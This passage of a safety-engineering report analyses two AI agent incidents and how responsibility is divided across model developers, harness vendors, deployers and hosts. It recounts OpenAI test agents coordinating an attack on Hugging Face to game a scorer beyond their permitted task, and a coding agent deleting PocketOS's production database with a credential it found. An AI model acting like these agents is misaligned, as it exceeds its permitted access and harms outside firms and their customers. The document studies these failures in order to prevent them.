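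OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the researchers' report, though the researchers stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

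A narrow inquiry is faster. METR had said that one could establish basic facts sooner than a full investigation, which could take weeks or months. The researchers published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms. OpenAI also widened their access when they pointed out gaps. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use these to learn how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not to estimate what proportion of agents joined in. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

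The wider sample helped produce findings that are missing from OpenAI's account. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. That belief came from a published description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. This false process model contributed to the attack, and hiding the answers more securely would not have corrected it.

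Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompts. Wijk and colleagues found that the prompts clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would help the group. An analyst should therefore not rely on clearer instructions alone to prevent this behaviour.

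### The deletion at PocketOS

The PocketOS incident is closer to the coding agent example, because four firms shared control. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor supplied the harness, Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS set the task.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and sent the command using a Railway credential it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and on Saturday morning car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

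PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, the widest access available. Early reports conflict about whether Railway customers could limit a credential's access. Crane wrote that every Railway credential of this type gave full access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could also create credentials limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project.

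Crane was therefore wrong that all the credentials were equally powerful, but partly right about the available choices, because none of the narrower types Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single kind of action, such as changing domains. A credential restricted to staging would have blocked the deletion, but one for managing the live service's domains would probably have needed access to production. Abdelwahab also accepts that Railway had not made it obvious which type a customer should choose.

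Accounts of the backups also differ. Several reports, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), state that all the backups were lost. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, said that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has scheduled any. The deletion command had made the customer's own backups appear unavailable. Railway later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware reports that Crane confirmed this.

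So the data survived, but for more than a day PocketOS had no recent copy it could reach, and Railway could not tell it whether recovery was possible. Of the two losses in the coding agent example, PocketOS suffered the interrupted service but not the permanent deletion. A hazard analysis that included the hosting firm could have identified the disaster backups in advance, and the need for someone to explain how to restore them.

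Crane also published the agent's explanation for deleting the volume. When asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, and that it had broken an instruction against destructive actions. This fits the facts, but a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards that doesn't reflect what led to its choice. Investigators would need the logs to see what information the agent had when it sent the command. The broken instruction is stronger evidence because it is another case of a rule in a prompt that no software enforced.

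Railway changed its own system so that the 48-hour delay on deleting a volume through its website also applies to commands sent directly by software. Those commands used to take effect at once. Railway had designed that route for scripts written by people who had already decided what to delete, but an agent that made the decision for itself could use it too, so this was also an inherited context, like the software from Ariane 4. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, which was too late because the harm took nine seconds, but would be early enough with a 48-hour delay. OpenAI's new one-hour target for responding to alerts would not have helped PocketOS.

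### Comparing the two incidents

| Where the cause or harm lies | Hugging Face intrusion | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training had rewarded cheating and probing | The model chose a destructive fix without checking what it would affect |
| Agent | OpenAI had left out the safeguards of its products | The agent could read a credential with access to the whole account |
| Deployment | Runs shared a server, some tasks were probably impossible, and staff let a run continue | The host deleted at once, and the customer's own backups became unavailable |
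| Outside parties | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and a user of another service | Car rental firms and their customers |

The causes at the model boundary are the least certain in both cases. OpenAI's review shows that cheating increased during training, but not how much that increase raised the likelihood of the attack. For PocketOS, the evidence is one run and the agent's own explanation. The causes at the deployment boundary are easier to confirm because someone can inspect a server or a backup system to see how it worked. They are therefore better documented, but not necessarily more important.

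People who explain an incident may also tend to blame others. Crane blamed the incident on failures by Cursor, failures by Railway and poor backup design, but PocketOS had also left the credential where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data with another provider. Abdelwahab admitted several faults at Railway but attributed the deletion itself to an agent that had misread its task.

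At least one firm besides PocketOS has lost its backups along with its data. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who writes for the database software company Prisma, mentions an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's RDS hosting service and its snapshots (saved copies). He argues that such cases "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. The recovery at PocketOS partly supports him, since a copy beyond the agent's reach protected the data regardless of how the model behaved. But Railway's deletion delay protects only data held at Railway. If the model tends to use any credential it finds, it could do the same at a host that deletes immediately, and only a change to the model or to the agent's access would reduce that risk.

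## Joining the analyses when several firms control the agent

Any of the four firms involved could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and control of the example coding agent is split in the same way. Even if each firm analyses its own part well, all four can miss a hazard that comes from how the parts fit together, so someone has to join the analyses.

### What each firm can see, change and test

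| Firm | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and test results; customers' requests, if it runs the model for them | Weights and training; filters on its own service | How often the model sends unneeded deletions in a simulated company |
| Harness vendor | Harness code and standing instructions; problems that customers report | Instructions, memory, tools and approval screens | Whether tool output reaches the model complete, and commands reach the tools unchanged |
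| Software company | Tasks, agent logs, approvals and the credentials it has issued | Settings, credentials, review procedures and choice of suppliers | The whole agent in a copy of its own systems; how carefully programmers read requests |
| Hosting firm | Commands that arrive, the credential on each, and the layout of its storage | What each credential permits, how fast deletions take effect, and where backups go | Whether a deletion also removes backups, and whether it can restore them |

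The software company sees the most, but its records don't cover what happens inside the hosting firm's systems. The hosting firm receives a deletion command with a valid credential and usually cannot tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. The model developer may see the text of the command but not its effect, and it sees neither if the software company runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

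One of the most useful tests checks whether a deletion also removes the backups, and it needs two firms. It requires sending a real deletion command to a disposable database, using a credential like the agent's. The software company can send the command, but only the hosting firm can confirm that it stores the disposable database the same way as the production one.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a firm take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. By this rule, the model developer measures the model's tendencies and the hosting firm tests its own backups. The rule is less helpful for the test with the disposable database, because each firm has half of what the test needs. The software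 company is probably best placed to organise that test, since it chose the suppliers and would be among the first to suffer the loss.

### How the law divides the same chain

The EU's AI Act divides the supply chain near the model boundary. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system in its own right. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the Commission describes its thinking about them as preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a firm builds an agent on someone else's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately, and the duties for each may fall on different firms.

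The AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. So the model developer in the example is the provider of a general-purpose model, the harness vendor is the provider of an AI system if it sells the agent under its own name, and the software company is a deployer. If the software company assembled its own agent from a model and a free harness, it could become a provider too. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns such companies that the model provider's compliance work does not cover their agent.

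The hosting firm has neither role if it only stores the database, even though its storage can determine whether a deletion is permanent. EU data protection law does apply to the firm if the database holds personal data.

Several duties already apply in December 2026. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the firms that build on them, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August. Transparency rules for agents that deal with people or generate content took effect the same day. Nannini and colleagues list coding agents under those rules and under the Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for products with digital elements. If the harness vendor sells its agent as a program that customers install, that law has required it to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The law may not cover an agent that customers reach only through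 a website.

The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does, so the same model and harness could be high-risk when they rank job applicants but not when they write ordinary code. For high-risk systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires something close to a joined analysis. The provider and the firms that supply its models, tools or services must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The regulation also extends such cooperation to providers of general-purpose models and makes breaches punishable, as in the provisional deal reported in MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. But the duty does not start until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2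 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The firms behind an ordinary coding agent may never have to sign such an agreement.

Supervision is also split. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also supervises an agent when the same corporate group makes the agent and the model. The harness vendor in the example is a separate firm, so a national authority would normally supervise both it and the software company.

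The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models applies to providers of models that pose systemic risk, not to AI systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the software into which others will foreseeably integrate the model. They are to take account of the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the model's interactions with other AI systems, and to test it with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that they must repeat the risk assessment when the model's use or integration changes substantially, or when they expect it to. They also have 14 days to give documentation to firms that build on the model, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay.

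This resembles the car industry's practice of developing a part without having seen the vehicle it will go into. But the Code's safety chapter is about very large-scale harm, such as major cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI, so a developer could follow it carefully without measuring how often its model deletes a customer's database.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers less of the chain because it places duties only on developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This requirement extends the law past the model boundary, but only inside the developer's organisation. The harness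 vendor, the software company and the hosting firm have no duties under the law unless they also develop frontier models. A developer can prepare for both regimes in one document, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) does for a fictional company.

The law therefore leaves the firms in the example to arrange most of the joining by contract, though they can reuse some of the legal work. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An analyst could draw much of the deployment diagram from that inventory.

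### Passing requirements down and assumptions back up

In a nested analysis, one firm analyses the whole deployment and the others analyse their parts in more detail. The software company would take the lead in four steps:

1. It starts from its losses and finds the hazards at the deployment boundary. One is that a single command can reach every copy of the production data. The matching constraint is that no command the agent can send may destroy the last usable copy.
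2. It turns the constraint into a safety requirement for each part. The model should ask before deleting anything that its context labels as production. The harness should pass those labels on intact and hold every deletion for approval. The company's own staff should issue credentials that expire with the task. The hosting firm should keep a copy that no customer credential can delete.
3. Each firm analyses its own part against its requirement. It reports what it can promise and the boundary assumptions on which the promise depends.
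4. The software company checks every assumption against the other parts, and changes something if one turns out to be false.

The checks could follow a procedure from Carlucci and colleagues, who derived requirements from AI developers' published plans and marked each as evidenced, violated or unknown. They treat every unknown as a specific request for disclosure. Marking assumptions this way is better than just listing them, because a reader can see at once which ones nobody has confirmed.

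The check can be stated more exactly. Let part i promise Gᵢ as long as its assumptions Aᵢ hold, and let E be what the company accepts about the world outside all the parts. A joined analysis then needs two things:

E and all the promises Gᵢ together rule out the hazard

each Aᵢ follows from E and the promises of the other parts

Promises that meet both conditions can still fail if they depend on each other. Suppose the harness vendor promises that no unconfirmed deletion will take effect, assuming that the hosting firm asks for confirmation. The hosting firm makes the same promise, assuming that whoever sends the command has already confirmed it. Each assumption matches the other firm's promise, so the paperwork is complete, but neither firm asks for confirmation. To prevent this, at least one firm has to make a promise that does not depend on the other. For example, the hosting firm could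 promise to delay every deletion by 48 hours, whoever sends it.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for separate safety cases for stages of AI development, such as pretraining, because it splits up interrelated steps and undermines a holistic evaluation. A nested analysis could have the same problem. At OpenAI, someone could have written a sound analysis of the container and another of the package server without mentioning that agents might use the server to communicate with each other. Starting from the losses of the whole deployment makes such omissions less likely, but it works only if somebody keeps the full diagram and has time to look for connections that no firm has reported.

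### Four assumptions for the coding agent

A boundary assumption is useful only if it is specific enough that someone could check it and find it false. "The model is safe" and "the data is backed up" are too vague for that. The four assumptions below are specific enough, and all their numbers are invented.

| Boundary assumption | Who relies on it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| In this harness, with these tools and instructions, the model sends at most one destructive command that its task does not need per 10,000 tasks | Software company | The company repeats the developer's tests in its own harness |
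| Programmers refuse at least nine in ten of these commands, including during an outage | Harness vendor, which designed the approval screen | The company plants harmless fake deletion requests and counts refusals |
| Of the commands that programmers approve, at most one in ten can reach production, because most tasks run without a credential for it | Software company | The company lists every credential the agent can find, and the hosting firm confirms what each one permits |
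| When a command destroys production data, a recent backup survives and the firms can restore it at least 99 times in 100 | Software company | Both firms delete and restore a disposable database |

Some of these checks need far fewer trials than others. By the earlier 3/n rule for rare failures, 30 planted requests would be enough to check the approvals if programmers refused them all. Checking the backups would take about 300 successful restorations, and checking the model would take 30,000 tasks without a failure, or a month's work at 1,000 tasks a day. Few companies will restore a database 300 times, but they can inspect how the backups work, which would quickly reveal whether deleting the database also deletes its copies.

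### What the assumptions are worth together

The same invented numbers show why one firm's result says little about the loss. Let N be the number of tasks a year, m the chance that a task produces an unneeded destructive command, a the share of these commands that approval stops, p the share of the rest that reach production, and b the chance that no backup survives. The expected number of unrecoverable losses a year is

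L = N × m × (1 − a) × p × b

At 1,000 tasks a day, the agent performs N = 365,000 tasks a year. One destructive command per 10,000 tasks makes 36.5 a year. Approval stops 90 per cent of them, which leaves 3.65. One in ten of those reaches production, or 0.365 a year, and the backups fail one time in 100. That gives 0.00365 unrecoverable losses a year, or about one every 274 years.

If the agent's credential can also delete the backups, b is 1 and the expected number is 0.365 a year. If tired programmers also stop only 40 per cent of the commands, the expected number rises to 2.19 a year.

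| Deployment | Approval stops | Backups fail | Unrecoverable losses a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 90% | 1 in 100 | 0.00365 | 0.4% |
| The agent can delete the backups | 90% | always | 0.365 | 31% |
| The agent can delete the backups and approval is weak | 40% | always | 2.19 | 89% |

(The last column treats losses as independent events, so that the chance is 1 − e^(−L).)

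The expected number of losses is 600 times as high in the last row as in the first, although the model sends the same number of destructive commands in both. If the developer made the model ten times safer, the last figure would fall to 0.219, still 60 times the first. With sound backups, weak approval raises the first figure sixfold, to 0.0219, whereas losing the backups raises it a hundredfold. With these numbers, the company should fix the backups first.

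Multiplying is legitimate only if each number is measured under the conditions left by the step before. A hosting firm might report truthfully that its backups fail once in 100 times, because it has tested them against broken disks. The company needs the failure rate after an agent has deleted the database, which could be very different. Suppose that just one in 20 of the commands that reach production also reaches the backups. The chance that no backup survives is then

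0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

and the expected number of losses is about 0.022 a year. A connection that matters in only one case in 20 has made the loss about six times as likely.

Backups also do little to reduce the example's other loss, the interruption of service. Even when all four assumptions hold, a destructive command reaches production 0.365 times a year, or once every two years and nine months. Customers would then be without the service until someone restored the data, as PocketOS's customers were.

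### Changes that require a new analysis

Any of five changes can make an assumption false without anyone intending it:

- A new model, or a new version of the old one, invalidates the measured rate of destructive commands. A developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight, so the software company's contract should fix the version or require notice.
- A new tool can open another route to production, or be dangerous only in combination with the old ones. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority advises against letting an agent process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting people, all without human oversight. If the coding agent already does two of these, a tool for reading web pages could add the third.
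- A new credential changes which commands can reach production and perhaps the backups. The company and the hosting firm should find out what it permits by trying it on a disposable database.
- A new shared store, such as a package server or a common memory, connects runs that the analyst had treated as separate.
- A second agent brings its own permissions and can pass on mistakes. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites Singapore's guidance that one agent's error can quickly cascade to others. The number of pairs to consider grows as n(n − 1)/2, so five agents that can all communicate make ten pairs.

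The law also has triggers, but they are less sensitive. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This matters mainly for high-risk systems. A programmer who gives the coding agent a broader credential would probably not be making a substantial modification, even though that change multiplies the expected losses by 100 in the invented example.

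Software can detect most of these changes. The company could record the model version, the tools, the credentials and what they permit, the shared stores and the other agents, and have a program compare this record with the running agent before each task. If they differed, the agent would be unable to delete anything until a named person had checked the affected assumptions. A new credential, for example, would require rechecking production access and the backups but not the model's tendencies. The program would not detect approvals becoming careless over months of ordinary work, so the company also needs a fixed date for reviewing everything. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers keep re-evaluating military systems in this way until they are decommissioned.

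### Whether firms will share enough

Firms have good reasons not to take part in a joint analysis. A model developer treats its training methods as trade secrets. A detailed description of where a hosting firm keeps its backups would help an attacker. A customer's lawyers could quote a written promise in court, which gives every firm a reason to promise as little as possible. A small software company also has little bargaining power over a large developer, and a host with thousands of customers cannot negotiate with each one.

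But a nested analysis mostly needs answers to narrow questions. Answering "Does a deletion sent with this type of credential also remove the backups?" reveals little, and the hosting firm can publish one answer for all its customers. Railway did something like this after the PocketOS deletion, when Abdelwahab described the types of credential it offers. For more sensitive details, such as security vulnerabilities, Barrett, Newman and colleagues suggest that a firm can leave them out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. An auditor could then tell the software company whether an assumption holds without saying why.

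The 2026 amendment to the AI Act will help in some cases, but it has gaps even for high-risk systems. Suppose a customer turned a general agent into one that screens job applicants. The original provider would have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The rule on written agreements also exempts those who publish tools, services or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. That exemption matters less because a customer with the right expertise can read the code.

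When a firm refuses to answer, the software company can assume the worst and calculate how much that adds to its expected costs. If the hosting firm will not say whether the agent could delete the backups, the company sets b to 1 and expects 0.365 losses a year instead of 0.00365. With an invented cost of €2 million per loss, the difference is about €720,000 a year. That is an upper limit on what the answer is worth, because the backups may be safe. If the company thinks there is a one in ten chance that the agent could delete them, the expected cost of not knowing is about €72,000 a year. Keeping a separate copy with another provider may well cost less, and it makes the hosting firm's answer much less important.

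This works for the backups because the company can buy a separate backup instead of relying on the missing information. It works fairly well for deletions in general, since the company can withhold credentials whatever the model's tendencies are. The model developer's silence is a bigger problem when the harm comes through work the agent has to be allowed to do. An agent with no access to production can still write a faulty migration script that a colleague approves and runs. To judge how likely that is, the company would want to know how the developer trained the model and which failures it has already seen. Separate backups and narrower credentials don't provide that information.
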